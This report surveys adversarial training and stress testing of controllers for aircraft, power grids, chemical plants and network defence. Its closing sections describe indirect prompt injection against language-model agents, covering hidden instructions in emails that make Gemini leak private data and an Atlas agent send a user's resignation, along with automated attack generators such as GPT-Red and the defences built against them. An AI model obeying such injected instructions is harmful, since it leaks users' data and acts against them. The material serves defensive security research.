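The higher count for TCAS is only weak evidence that ACAS X is safer, since a count depends on how well each search went. Large random simulations give better evidence. In the largest, of 75 million encounters, near collisions were 17% less likely with ACAS X than with TCAS. In a separate set of encounters, ACAS X gave about half as many alerts as TCAS.

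### Did the findings change the design?

Lee and colleagues reported the failures to the ACAS X developers and say their results contributed to the case for certification. RTCA, a US aviation standards body, accepted ACAS X as the next standard in September 2018. TCAS was still the system regulators required in 2025, according to Katz and colleagues.

Lee and colleagues name no design change that resulted from a failure they found. The developers of both systems were working on the coordination fault, but they had already known about it. The clearest benefit was therefore a better understanding of the remaining risk. Only a mathematical proof could show that no failures are left, and such proofs usually cover a simplified model or part of the system.

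Adaptive stress testing only tests a system. To use it for training, engineers would have to feed the failures back into the design and search again. With ACAS X, they could make the dangerous manoeuvres more probable in the model used to compute the table, then recompute the table. But overstating how often pilots fly this way would probably bring back some of the unnecessary alerts.

### Flight management systems

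A flight management system guides an aircraft along its route. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested the part of one such system that turns a list of waypoints into a detailed path. The system was a commercial product still in development, and the team included engineers from GE, an aircraft equipment maker.

The adversary chose the waypoints and the wind for flights from San Francisco to Los Angeles. A turn counted as a failure if its stated length differed by more than 10 feet from the length implied by its angle and radius. Unlike Lee and colleagues, Moss and colleagues also rewarded the adversary for larger errors. The table compares four ways of choosing test flights, with 5,000 runs each. The cross-entropy method repeatedly shifts its sampling towards the cases that come closest to failing.

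| Method | Runs that failed | First failure |
|---|---|---|
| Routes from a navigation database | 0 | none |
| Random waypoints | 5 | run 128 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | run 249 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 4,394 | run 61 |

The developers already tested routes from the navigation database, but those routes revealed no failures here. The total number of failures found by adaptive stress testing exaggerates its advantage, because the adversary kept producing variations on failures it had already found. Its lead over random sampling was much smaller in the time to first failure, which it reached about twice as fast.

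Many of the failures occurred when the same waypoint appeared twice in a row, which is possible but unlikely. Others, which only adaptive stress testing found, involved waypoints that were merely close together. In one, two waypoints were about 486 feet apart, and the predicted turn ran about three nautical miles past its intended end.

Moss and colleagues passed the failures to the system's engineers but do not report any fixes. They also did not establish whether an aircraft would have flown the faulty turns, which would require simulating the rest of the flight management system and the aircraft itself.

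### Training a small aircraft against an adversary

In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, researchers at Virginia Tech and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras trained a defender against an adversary. The defender controlled a simulated 4.9-kilogram propeller aircraft with a wingspan of about two metres, and had to follow looping paths in gusty wind by adjusting the elevator, ailerons, rudder and throttle.

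The adversary could change six aerodynamic coefficients, which determine the forces on the aircraft and how strongly it rolls, pitches and yaws. It could, for example, make the wings produce less lift than the model predicted. It acted 25 times a second, and the researchers used flight data to set limits on how large and how fast its changes could be. The two agents trained in turns, as in RARL.

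For comparison, the researchers trained other controllers against random changes within the same limits. They trained four controllers for each combination of method and training length, and tested each one in 1,000 simulated flights. The table shows the average for each group of four. The adversary in these tests had trained against a separate controller, so none of the tested controllers had faced it in training.

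| Training | Rounds | Average distance from path | Largest distance from path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 100 | 4.76 m | 8.50 m |
| Random changes | 500 | 4.94 m | 8.81 m |
| Adversary | 100 | 5.83 m | 10.85 m |
| Adversary | 500 | 4.21 m | 6.46 m |

After 100 rounds, the controllers trained against the adversary were the worst, probably because the adversary was improving before they had learned to fly well. After 500 rounds they were the best, with a largest error 24% smaller than that of the best randomly trained group. All four adversarially trained controllers did better on this measure than any of the eight randomly trained ones. The extra simulation needed for the adversary probably doesn't explain the result, since five times as much training on random changes did not make the aircraft follow the path more closely.

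The test was fairly demanding, but it did not use an adversary trained against the finished controllers. During training, the adversary tended to keep the coefficients at their limits because its reward, unlike the one in adaptive stress testing, did not favour likely disturbances. The controllers may therefore have been trained on larger errors than a real aircraft would usually encounter.

The researchers then trained another controller against the adversary for 1,000 rounds and compared it with one that control engineers had designed from a mathematical model of the aircraft. Under adversarial changes, the trained controller's average error was 2.77 metres, compared with 5.96 metres for the engineered one. Under random changes, the errors were 2.29 and 4.98 metres. This comparison does not show how much the adversary contributed, because it included no controller trained on random changes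 for 1,000 rounds. All the results come from simulation, and the researchers leave flight tests to future work.

### Air combat

Learned policies have flown fighter aircraft. In simulated dogfights organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency, the agent in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) beat an F-16 pilot 5–0. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) reports that AI software later flew a modified F-16 against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. According to DARPA (2026), by July 2026 an AI agent was also flying a converted F-16 from the regular fleet, with a pilot on board to monitor it.

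DARPA does not say in its announcements whether the software trained against learning opponents, so these flights are not evidence for adversarial training. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that the earlier test aircraft did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative adversaries.

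## Does it work for power grids and industrial plants?

In a simulated power grid, training against an adversary helped a controller keep the power on about seven times longer under attack. The trained controller still suffered blackouts, though, and the researchers do not report testing it against a new adversary. There is much less evidence from chemical plants and other industrial systems.

A grid operator has to keep the load on every line below the level at which the line overheats, sags towards the ground or damages equipment. As van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) explain in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, nobody can direct power from a particular generator to a particular customer. Power spreads across the available lines according to the laws of physics, so when one line goes out of service, the others take over its load.

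Suppose three identical lines supply a city, and each can carry 100 megawatts. If each carries 60 and one fails, the other two carry 90 each, and the city keeps its power. If each carries 70 and one fails, the other two have to carry 105 each. When one of these overheats and disconnects, the last line has to carry 210, and the city loses power. In both cases, no line was overloaded before the first failure, but only the grid with 60 megawatts per line met the N-1 rule.

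An operator can correct a dangerous situation by changing how much each generator produces, but this costs money because producers have to be flexible. It costs almost nothing to disconnect or reconnect a line, or to split a substation so that the lines meeting there are no longer all joined. Researchers have turned to reinforcement learning because there are so many possible arrangements to choose from. Pan and colleagues count about 2 × 10²¹ for a simulated grid with 36 substations.

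An adversary that can cut one line at a time suits this task because it looks for the most damaging single loss, which a grid must withstand to meet the N-1 rule. Omnes and colleagues, who work at the French grid operator RTE, also used one because operators will have too little time to simulate every line loss. Operators check the rule by simulating the loss of each line over the coming hours, but they are moving from updates every three hours to updates every 15 minutes. Training a controller on line cuts does much of this work in advance.

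### Competitions with and without an opponent

RTE's competition provided a rough test of this idea in 2020, when one round had no opponent and another included the opponent that cuts lines at random, favouring heavily loaded ones. Omnes and colleagues ran four of the top controllers in both settings, along with a simple program that reconnects lines. A controller scores 0 if it performs the same as one that does nothing, 80 if it completes the scenario, and more than 80 if it also lowers operating costs.

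| Controller | Built for the round with | Score, no opponent | Score, with opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| rl_agnet | opponent | 71.21 | 61.05 |
| binbinchen | opponent | 63.97 | 52.42 |
| lujixiang | opponent | 73.73 | 45.00 |
| zenghsh3 | no opponent | 58.21 | 19.10 |
| Reconnects lines only | baseline | 25.75 | 10.76 |

The controllers built for the round with an opponent scored higher in both settings. But different teams built the controllers with different methods, and only one strong controller came from the other round. Omnes and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot draw a firm conclusion from these scores.

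They also measured how well each controller prepared the grid for a loss that had not yet happened. At every step of 24 week-long scenarios, they simulated the loss of each of the ten lines the opponent could cut and checked whether any other line would overload. The score was

w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + … + w₁₀S₁₀,

where S is 1 if nothing overloads and 0 if something does. The losses that cause overloads come first in the sum, and the weights w shrink so quickly that the first two make up 95% of the total. A grid that could withstand nine of the ten losses therefore gets only about 22% of the maximum, and one that could withstand eight gets 5%.

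The rl_agnet controller had the highest score in almost every scenario. Losing any one of the ten lines was less likely to cause an overload under rl_agnet than under the program that only reconnects lines. The other two controllers built for the round with an opponent did no better than that simple program. Omnes and colleagues suspect that these two rely on repairing the grid after a line is cut, which this score doesn't measure. An opponent can therefore produce good competition results without teaching a controller to plan ahead.

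### Training against learned cuts

Pan and colleagues trained an adversary to choose which lines to cut, instead of choosing them at random. Under its attack, PARL, the controller that won the 2020 round with an opponent, lasted 7 steps instead of 864. Success against random cuts had evidently not prepared it for learned ones. The adversary could also cut lines more often, about every four hours, compared with once a day for the competition's opponent. At the faster rate, PARL lasted just 155 steps even against a program that picked lines at random with a preference for loaded ones.

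An attacker can defeat a controller without having access to it. Pan and colleagues trained an adversary against KAIST, the controller that won the round without an opponent, and used it on NANYANG, which finished third. NANYANG's survival fell from 451 steps to 98. An adversary trained against NANYANG reduced KAIST's survival from 790 steps to 118, while one trained against a much weaker controller reduced it only to 444.

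Keeping a controller's code secret is therefore poor protection. Pan and colleagues conclude that the adversary learns which lines are critical to the grid, rather than just exploiting the quirks of one controller. The attack on KataGo, by comparison, won only a few percent of its games against other Go programs. If an attack depends on the grid's own weak points, learning to resist it should also help with ordinary outages on the same lines.

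To test this as a form of training, Pan and colleagues trained KAIST for 100 rounds without an adversary, then for another 100 while an adversary cut lines. The table shows how many steps, out of 864, the resulting controllers survived on ten test scenarios. "Weighted" cuts are random cuts that favour loaded lines.

| Trained against | Score, no cuts | Steps, no cuts | Steps, random cuts | Steps, weighted cuts | Steps, learned cuts |
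|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 41.2 | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random cuts | 42.2 | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Weighted cuts | 44.9 | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| Learned cuts | 56.3 | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

Training against random or weighted cuts gave the controller no protection from the learned attack. Training against the learned adversary helped with every kind of cut, and it protected the controller from random cuts better than training on random cuts did. This is good evidence that the controller learned more than how to counter one opponent.

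It also completed all ten scenarios when nobody cut any lines, and its ordinary score rose by more than a third. The extra training time probably doesn't explain this, because the controllers trained against random and weighted cuts improved much less.

The hardened controller still has a serious weakness. Surviving 333 steps means keeping the power on for just under 28 hours of a three-day scenario. Its score under the learned attack was −39.0, worse than that of a controller that does nothing on an undisturbed grid.

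### What the test left out

Pan and colleagues kept the adversary fixed while the controller trained, because earlier work by Gleave, Dennis and colleagues had suggested that training both sides in turn is slow and may not add robustness. They left alternating training for future work. Their final test against learned cuts used the same kind of adversary that the controller had practised against, and they do not report training a new one against the hardened controller.

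The 333 steps are therefore not an estimate of the worst case. In Go, defenders learned to beat the adversary they trained with and then lost to new ones. Grid defenders may do better, because an adversary limited to about ten lines has far fewer attacks available than a Go player. But the adversary can still choose the order and timing of its cuts, and it can make about 17 of them in a three-day scenario. Pan and colleagues could have added a new adversary to the experiment with little extra work, since they had already built the tools to train one.

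The adversary also could not cut the lines whose loss blacks out the grid at once, although these lines matter most under the N-1 rule. The controller might have prevented some of these blackouts by rearranging the grid before the cut, as in the example of the three lines to the city. Removing the lines excludes those solvable cases along with the impossible ones, so the results do not show that the hardened controller meets the N-1 rule.

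*Data Poisoning*, a 2024 paper on threats to grid resilience, argues that outages are now frequent enough for operators to need more protection than the N-1 rule, which requires a grid to keep running after losing any one component. In training, an adversary could reflect this by cutting several lines at once, but more of the resulting cases might be unsolvable.

### Grid benchmarks since then

Several later studies include an opponent, but it usually follows a fixed rule. In *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025), the opponent cuts lines at random and then must wait before attacking again. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) limits random cuts to two or four a day. *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) allows cuts on any line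 at every step, to represent a natural disaster that keeps spreading. Random cuts prepared KAIST badly for learned ones, so good results against such opponents are weak evidence of how an agent would handle a deliberate attack.

*Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) compares controllers trained with and without an opponent. Those trained with one earned less reward during training, but their results varied less between runs. The paper interprets the smaller variation as a sign of more robust policies, but this is weak evidence because a hard opponent could also keep scores similarly low in every run.

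*Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* by Dogoulis and Cordy (2026) uses a harder benchmark. Its largest grid approximates the French system as it might look around 2035, with more wind and solar power. The opponent can cut up to three lines at once, one in each of three regions. In test scenarios lasting seven days (2,017 steps), an ordinary learned controller survived 113 steps on average, and Dogoulis and Cordy's own survived 435. A specialised controller adapted from a 2023 competition winner did best, surviving 718 steps, or about two and a half days.

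On a 36-substation grid with no opponent, Dogoulis and Cordy's controller lasted 1,774 steps. The opponent cannot account for the whole difference, because the grids also differ in size and in how much their power supply varies. The study shows that controllers still cope badly with several cuts at once, but it does not show whether adversarial training would help, because it does not compare training with and without the opponent.

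Most progress in the competitions has come from other methods. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) lists the leading approaches from 2019 to 2023, which include imitation of good decisions, search through possible actions and hand-written rules. None of the entries mentions a learned adversary. The paper's own controller simulates several moves ahead before it acts, and it survived for 98.43% of the available time on a grid with 14 substations. Looking ahead can be combined with training against an adversary, though. In Go, deeper search made KataGo harder to beat but did not remove its weakness.

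### False voltage readings

Operators of the local networks that supply homes and businesses also have to keep the voltage steady. In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) trained a controller for a simulated local network with 123 connection points and 20 solar installations. The controller adjusts solar inverters, batteries and other equipment once an hour to keep the voltage within 5% of its nominal value while wasting little energy.

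The attacker changes the voltage readings but not the network itself. It can shift each reading by up to 0.1, where the nominal voltage is 1. This is twice the permitted deviation, so a false reading can make a safe voltage look dangerous or hide a real problem.

Only the defender learns in this study. The attacker uses one-step and repeated attacks, adapted from those on image classifiers, to find readings that push the defender towards the action it rates worst. The repeated attack takes 20 steps and is stronger. Chung and Zhang used no attacks in the first 1,000 of 9,000 training episodes, because strong attacks at the start made learning unstable. After that, they used attacks about half the time.

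The table shows how often the voltage went out of range during 50 simulated days. The reward is negative because it adds up penalties, so a number closer to zero is better.

| Trained against | Reward, no attack | Violations, one-step attack | Violations, 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | −7.11 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| One-step attack | −6.88 | 0 | 257 |
| 20-step attack | −6.73 | 0 | 0 |

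Training on the stronger attack eliminated the violations under both attacks and slightly improved performance without an attack. The controller trained on the weaker attack was still vulnerable to the stronger one, as Mądry and colleagues had found with image classifiers.

This test is more demanding than Pan and colleagues' in one respect, because the attacker computes its false readings from the network it is attacking and so can adapt to the hardened controller. But it looks for the most harmful reading at each moment rather than planning an attack over the whole day, which can miss worse outcomes. Against the undefended controller, the 20-step attack caused more voltage violations than the one-step attack but reduced the reward less, to −19.96 compared with −23.34. A learned adversary, which Chung and Zhang did not try, might find a worse attack than either. They also did not test the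 controller with broken lines, so their results do not bear on the N-1 rule.

*Learning-Enabled Adaptive Voltage Protection Against Load Alteration Attacks On Smart Grids* (2024) trains both an attacker and a defender. The attacker falsifies temperature readings in internet-connected heating and cooling systems, which then draw more or less power at the grid's most unstable point. The defender adjusts the thresholds at which existing voltage protection switches on. The paper proves that this game has an equilibrium and argues that the trained defender can therefore counter any attack of this kind, but that follows only if training reaches the equilibrium.

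The researchers also ran the defence in real time with physical hardware connected to a simulated grid. This is more realistic than a software-only test because it can show whether the defence reacts quickly enough, but it still depends on an accurate simulation of the grid.

An attacker may also change its behaviour after the defender has finished training. *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (2026) tests a defender against such an attacker on a virtual power plant, a group of small energy sources that an operator runs as one. The attacker's characteristics drift between test episodes, and the defender infers them from its attack detector. The defender's estimate followed the changes but understated how aggressive the attacker was. The test measures whether the defender correctly identifies the type of attack, so it is better evidence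 of detection than of keeping the power on.

### Attackers and defenders that don't know about each other

A German research group has developed a more general version of the idea, called adversarial resilience learning. *Adversarial Resilience Learning* (Fischer, Memmen and colleagues, 2018) defines it as two groups of agents, attackers and defenders, that share one system but have conflicting goals. Each side has its own sensors and controls, and gets information about the other only through the other's effects on the system.

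This differs from robust adversarial reinforcement learning, in which both agents usually observe the full state, and is closer to an operator's situation. An unusual reading in a power grid could come from a surge of solar power, an accident or a cyberattack, as *The Adversarial Resilience Learning Architecture for AI-based Modelling, Exploration, and Operation* (2020) points out. A defender that has to respond without knowing the cause may learn something useful for all three.

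The agents also start with no knowledge of how a grid works, so an attacker can search for weaknesses engineers have not thought of. *Analyzing Power Grid, ICT, and Market Without Domain Knowledge* (2020) extends the search to the communication network and the electricity market. In its example, one attacking group controls three pieces of grid equipment, one entry point to the communication network and one market bidder. A test that covers only the grid could miss an attack that combines all three.

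The clearest results so far are about attack. In a small trial by Fischer and colleagues, the attacker learned to destabilize a simulated grid. Eric Veith, one of the method's developers, later worked on attackers that control small energy sources such as solar installations. *Learning to Attack Powergrids with DERs* (Veith et al., 2022) reports that a voltage controller with fixed rules is at a disadvantage against a learning opponent, which can keep searching for a weakness while the controller cannot adapt. This is a good argument for training defenders too, but it does not show how much safer training would make them.

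### Chemical plants

Chemical engineers have long had another way to deal with disturbances. A standard industrial controller, called a PID controller, measures how far a quantity such as temperature is from its target. It corrects this error based on how large it is, how it has built up over time and how fast it is changing, without information about what caused it.

*Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024) builds a PID controller into a learned policy. In one simulated test, the concentration of an ingredient entering the process suddenly changed, and the policy had no sensor to measure that concentration. The combined controller stayed close to its target. A purely learned controller settled on a compromise that tracked the target less well both before and after the change. No adversary took part, so this robustness came from the controller's structure and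 not from adversarial training.

The comparison suggests that engineers should try ordinary feedback before they add an adversary, at least when a sensor shows the error and the controller has time to correct it. Feedback offers less protection when the sensor's readings are false, or when a single event, such as a cut power line, causes a failure too quickly to correct.

*Safety-Critical Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances* (2020) does include an adversary. It uses a simplified model of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard test problem in which four chemicals react to form two products. The process is unstable without a controller. In one attack, the adversary can add any disturbance at each step. In another, it cancels the effect of the controller's actions, although the controller is still penalized for making them. The paper uses the same worst-case reasoning, but its controller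 learns while the process is running instead of training against an adversary beforehand.

*ARRTOC* (2023) covers adversarially robust process optimization, and *Active Reinforcement Learning for Robust Building Control* (2023) covers robust controllers for buildings. None of these studies concerns a water or nuclear plant. Results from power grids would not transfer automatically, because different plants fail in different ways and leave different amounts of time to respond.

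### Do such controllers run real grids or plants?

None of the studies described above reports that a controller hardened against an adversary has run a working grid or plant. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark for grid controllers, notes that human operators still change the grid's connections by hand, guided by what has worked before. Companies and grid operators may have run unpublished trials, but the published evidence comes from simulations and, for the adaptive voltage protection, from hardware connected to a simulation.

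Researchers disagree about how closely the simulations match reality. Pan and colleagues expect their results to carry over to real grids because they consider their grid of 36 substations and 59 lines close enough in size. Zetto and colleagues point out that real transmission networks have thousands of nodes. Size matters particularly for adversarial training, because a larger grid gives the adversary more lines to choose from, and failing to find weaknesses is then less reassuring.

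These agents are more likely to advise operators at first. According to van der Sar and colleagues, RTE started the competition to find out how reinforcement learning could support operators in planning and in real time. Before making a suggested change, an operator could simulate it, including how the grid would handle the loss of each important line. Training against an adversary could improve the suggestions without being the only protection against a blackout.

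## What does it contribute to security testing?

In computer security, the adversary models a real, intelligent opponent instead of bad luck, such as a storm that takes out a power line regardless of how important the line is. People who break into computer networks look for the weakest point and change their methods when a defence stops them.

An attacker changes which failures matter, because they can cause an unlikely failure on purpose and repeat it. Adaptive stress testing of aircraft systems, by contrast, favours likely failures. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a battery to distinguish safety, which concerns how often it fails in normal use, from security, which concerns how easily somebody can make it fail remotely.

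Security researchers set the adversary's budget in a threat model, which specifies what the attacker can change, what it knows and how often it can try. Setting the budget too low is especially risky in security testing because real attackers are not bound by it.

Organisations also test their defences by red teaming, in which they authorise people to attack a system and report its weaknesses. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI says some of the reports led to product fixes and others to further training of its classifiers. A learned adversary can automate part of this work, and developers can then train the defender on the attacks it finds.

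### Training network defenders in a simulator

An automated network defender watches for signs of a break-in and responds, for example by removing a malicious program or restoring a computer to a safe state. During training, usually in a simulator, it loses reward when the attacker takes over a computer or when its own response interrupts legitimate users.

One standard benchmark, CAGE Challenge Scenario 2, simulates a network of 13 computers. The attacker starts on an ordinary user's machine and tries to reach and disrupt a server that runs a critical service. The benchmark's two attackers follow fixed scripts. One takes the most direct route to the server, and the other takes over each part of the network before moving to the next.

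In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) studied what happens when the attacker can learn and gains new abilities. They tested two strong defenders: CardiffUni, which won the competition for this scenario, and KEEP, a newer one designed to cope with different network layouts. The attacker gained the ability to flood a computer with traffic and to break in more stealthily, which cut the chance of detection from 95% to 10%.

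The researchers froze each defender and trained attackers against it. An attack takes many steps, and the benchmark's reward gives the attacker little guidance along the way. So the researchers also trained attackers with a behaviour tree, which charts the stages of an attack, and rewarded progress through each stage. The table shows the share of time steps in which each attacker disrupted the critical service.

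| Defender | Attacker's new abilities | Scripted attackers | Learned, benchmark reward | Learned, reward by stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CardiffUni | none | 0% | 3% | 66% |
| CardiffUni | flooding | 0% | 4% | 61% |
| CardiffUni | stealth | 0% | 7% | 72% |
| CardiffUni | both | 0% | 24% | 67% |
| KEEP | none | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KEEP | flooding | 0% | 0% | 43% |
| KEEP | stealth | 0% | 14% | 71% |
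| KEEP | both | 0% | 15% | 63% |

Even against an attacker with no new abilities, CardiffUni had a serious weakness that the scripted attackers had missed. The results for KEEP depended heavily on the quality of the adversary. When attackers could flood computers, the one trained on the benchmark's reward never disrupted the service, while the one trained on the staged reward did so 43% of the time. A tester who relied on the first attacker would have judged KEEP safe.

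Potteiger and colleagues then trained KEEP further against a mixture of the learned attacker and the two scripted ones. The learned attacker's success rate fell from 43% to 0% with flooding, from 71% to 8% with stealth and from 63% to 0% with both. KEEP still stopped the scripted attackers every time, although its total penalty against the more direct one rose from 14.9 to between 17.8 and 24.9. That increase is small compared with the drop in its penalty against the learned attacker with both abilities, which fell from 894 to 40.

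This is good evidence that a defender can learn to stop a known attacker without forgetting older ones. It is weaker evidence of general security, because the attacker in the final test had learned to beat the old version of KEEP. The researchers do not report training a new attacker against the improved version, and neither do Pan and colleagues in their power-grid experiment.

### Letting both sides learn together

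In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Offensive and Defensive Agents*, Shahid, Ishum and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker and a defender in the same simulation. The simulation contains one computer with 10 to 15 ports (numbered channels for accepting traffic), three to seven of which are vulnerable. To break in, the attacker must send at least 300 requests to a vulnerable port from the same address. If it changes its address to avoid detection, the count starts again. The defender can limit traffic, close ports or set traps, but it loses reward for blocking ordinary users.

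With the standard settings, the attacker's win rate ended near zero. Without traps, the attacker won more often, and the defender had to limit traffic more aggressively, which also affected legitimate users.

The attacker's low win rate could mean that the defender was good, that the rules favoured the defender, or that the attacker never learned to attack well. Shahid and colleagues found that the attacker learned more slowly when a successful break-in required more requests, because it then earned its main reward less often. They do not report testing the finished defender against a new attacker, which would have helped to tell these explanations apart. They also warn that training both sides at once makes learning unstable, and suggest training them in turns or using a population of opponents, as other researchers have done with simulated robots.

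### What the simulators leave out

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 25 specialists from universities, companies and governments. It argues that training against fixed attackers produces brittle defenders, and recommends that attackers and defenders learn together where this is feasible. This is expert advice, not an experimental result, but CardiffUni's failure against a learned attacker supports it.

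Several of their other criticisms would apply even with a learned attacker:

- Some simulators give the defender information that no real monitoring tool could provide, such as a reliable list of the computers an attacker controls.
- Many simulators make the attacker and the defender take turns, although on a real network they act at the same time. Real actions also take different amounts of time.
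- Researchers often report only the average reward, which measures how well the defender learned the task as they defined it. Hicks and colleagues want them to report which computers came under attack and how often, and to repeat the training from several random starts.

Several researchers have reportedly found fundamental problems in the version of the simulator most often used for CAGE Challenge Scenario 2. An adversary could make such problems worse by exploiting them to win. The defender may then spend its training on attacks that are impossible on a real network, while the real weaknesses remain.

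*FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) cites a 2021 report on this simulator, which found that policies trained in it succeeded only 66% of the time on a matching emulated network, which runs real software on virtual machines. *FOE-Dreamer* doesn't give the success rate in simulation, so the size of the fall is unclear. An emulated network is also easier to control than a company's own network, which has real users and intruders.

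Du and Kiekintveld avoided the transfer by training a defender inside an emulated network from the start. The network has eight virtual machines with real, publicly known vulnerabilities, and programs in it imitate office workers. Every five seconds the defender can isolate or restart a machine, monitor it more closely, set up a decoy or do nothing. An episode has 100 of these steps and lasts about eight minutes.

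Training at this speed provides little data. Even with eight copies of the network running for three days, the defender could complete at most about 4,100 episodes. It therefore used those episodes to learn a predictive model of the network, and practiced mostly inside that model. The model separates the effects of the defender's actions from the effects of ordinary users' activity, and a separate neural network predicts what the attacker will do next.

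The table shows average loss per episode, which counts both the attacker's progress and disruption to users, so lower is better. The cautious attacker withdraws from a machine at any sign of a decoy, while the opportunistic one may continue if the target looks valuable. Rainbow and IQN are standard learning algorithms that don't build a model of the network.

| Defender | Cautious attacker | Opportunistic attacker |
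|---|---|---|
| No action | 178 | 285 |
| Hand-written rules | 138 | 88 |
| IQN | 118 | 84 |
| Rainbow | 102 | 76 |
| FOE-Dreamer | 48 | 38 |

FOE-Dreamer had about half the loss of the best alternative. Part of its advantage may come from extra information, because its training compared its predictions with the attacker's true actions, which Rainbow and IQN never received. When Du and Kiekintveld removed both the separation of effects and the prediction of the attacker, the losses rose to 78 and 58.

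The study shows that training in a realistic network is practical, but because both attackers followed fixed scripts, it doesn't show that training against a learning adversary is practical too. That would take much longer. Potteiger and colleagues trained each of their attackers for 12,500 episodes, also of 100 steps. At the speed of the emulated network, training a single attacker that way would take about nine days, and the defender would still have to be trained to respond.

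### Malicious instructions in emails and web pages

Developers of language models have gone further and used adversarial training in products that people already use. A language-model agent reads emails, web pages and files and acts for its user, for instance by sending a message. The model receives the user's request and the retrieved text together and does not reliably distinguish instructions from information, so an attacker can hide an instruction in an email and hope that the agent obeys it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

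This attacker can write whatever it likes, but only in the places it controls, so the small numerical limit on changes used for image classifiers doesn't apply. The correct response is also easy to state, since the agent should ignore the hidden instruction and finish the user's task.

Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind first measured how vulnerable the company's Gemini 2.0 model was without added defences. They used automated search methods that propose an attack, test it and then improve it. The attacks were designed to make the model send out private information, such as a passport number. In every setting, at least one method found an attack that worked on more than 70% of the test cases. A highly successful attack on a smaller version of the model cost less than $10 to develop.

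For the next version, Gemini 2.5, they turned the attacks into training data:

1. Generate a wide range of conversations in which the model uses tools such as email, with invented private data.
2. Use the search methods to produce thousands of successful attacks, and insert these into the conversations.
3. Run the model again with an added warning about private information, and keep the answers in which it ignores the attack and does what the user asked.
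4. Train the model to give such answers without the warning. Google DeepMind combined this with reinforcement learning.

They then reran the searches against the trained model. In the table, TAP and Actor Critic write attacks in ordinary language, while Beam Search produces strings of mostly meaningless text. The training data included attacks that misused the email tool but none that misused the calendar tool.

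| Tool the attack misuses | Search method | Success, Gemini 2.0 | Success, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The training lowered the attacks' success rate by an average of 47 percentage points. It almost eliminated the success of attacks that looked like nonsense and reduced that of most attacks in ordinary language. But TAP, the strongest method, still nearly always succeeded when it misused a tool that was new to the model.

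On 1,799 prompts with old attacks, developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had stopped there and not run the new searches, which revealed the 94.6%.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training, because Gemini 2.5 was also a more capable model. Its greater capability may have made it more vulnerable, since a model that is better at following instructions can also be better at following malicious ones.

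A much simpler defence worked better against TAP in the calendar test. A warning placed after the retrieved text, telling the model not to reveal private information, reduced TAP's success rate against Gemini 2.0 to 10.8%. Combining the warning with the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5 brought the rate down to 6.2%. The warning has a drawback, because users sometimes want an agent to share private information with someone they trust. Shi and colleagues recommend several layers of defence, since nobody can list every possible attack in advance.

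### Attackers that learn

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar process for an agent that operates a web browser. The company used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write the attacks. Before settling on an attack, this model can test it on a simulated copy of the agent and read the agent's reasoning, which outside attackers cannot see. In one case, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, and a malicious email led it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

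OpenAI trained the agent on the new attacks and released the improved version to all Atlas users. This is a rare public example of adversarial training in a deployed product. OpenAI published no success rates from before or after the change, so its effect is unknown. The company thinks prompt injection, like online fraud, will probably never be fully solved.

OpenAI published figures for a later attacker, GPT-Red. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained it together with a varied group of defending models:

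1. Choose a task, a defender, a harmful goal and a place where the attacker may insert text, such as the body of an email.
2. Let the attacker test and revise its attack on the defender a limited number of times.
3. Check that the final attack stays within the threat model. If it does not, the attacker earns nothing.
4. Insert the attack and let the defender continue its task.
5. Reward the attacker if it achieves its goal, and the defender if it resists and also completes the task.
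6. Update both models.

The last part of the defender's reward matters because a model that refused every request would be secure but useless, like a car that avoids accidents by never merging. The check in step 3 keeps the attacker from winning by changing things a real intruder could not reach.

Smaller experiments support the design. Defenders became more robust, and did so faster, when the attacker learned alongside them than when it was a fixed language model. An attacker trained against only one defender often settled on a narrow kind of attack, while one trained against nine found different attacks for different models. Attacks that worked on one model did not always work on the others. Vinitsky and colleagues used populations of adversaries for a similar purpose with robots, but here the variety is among the defenders.

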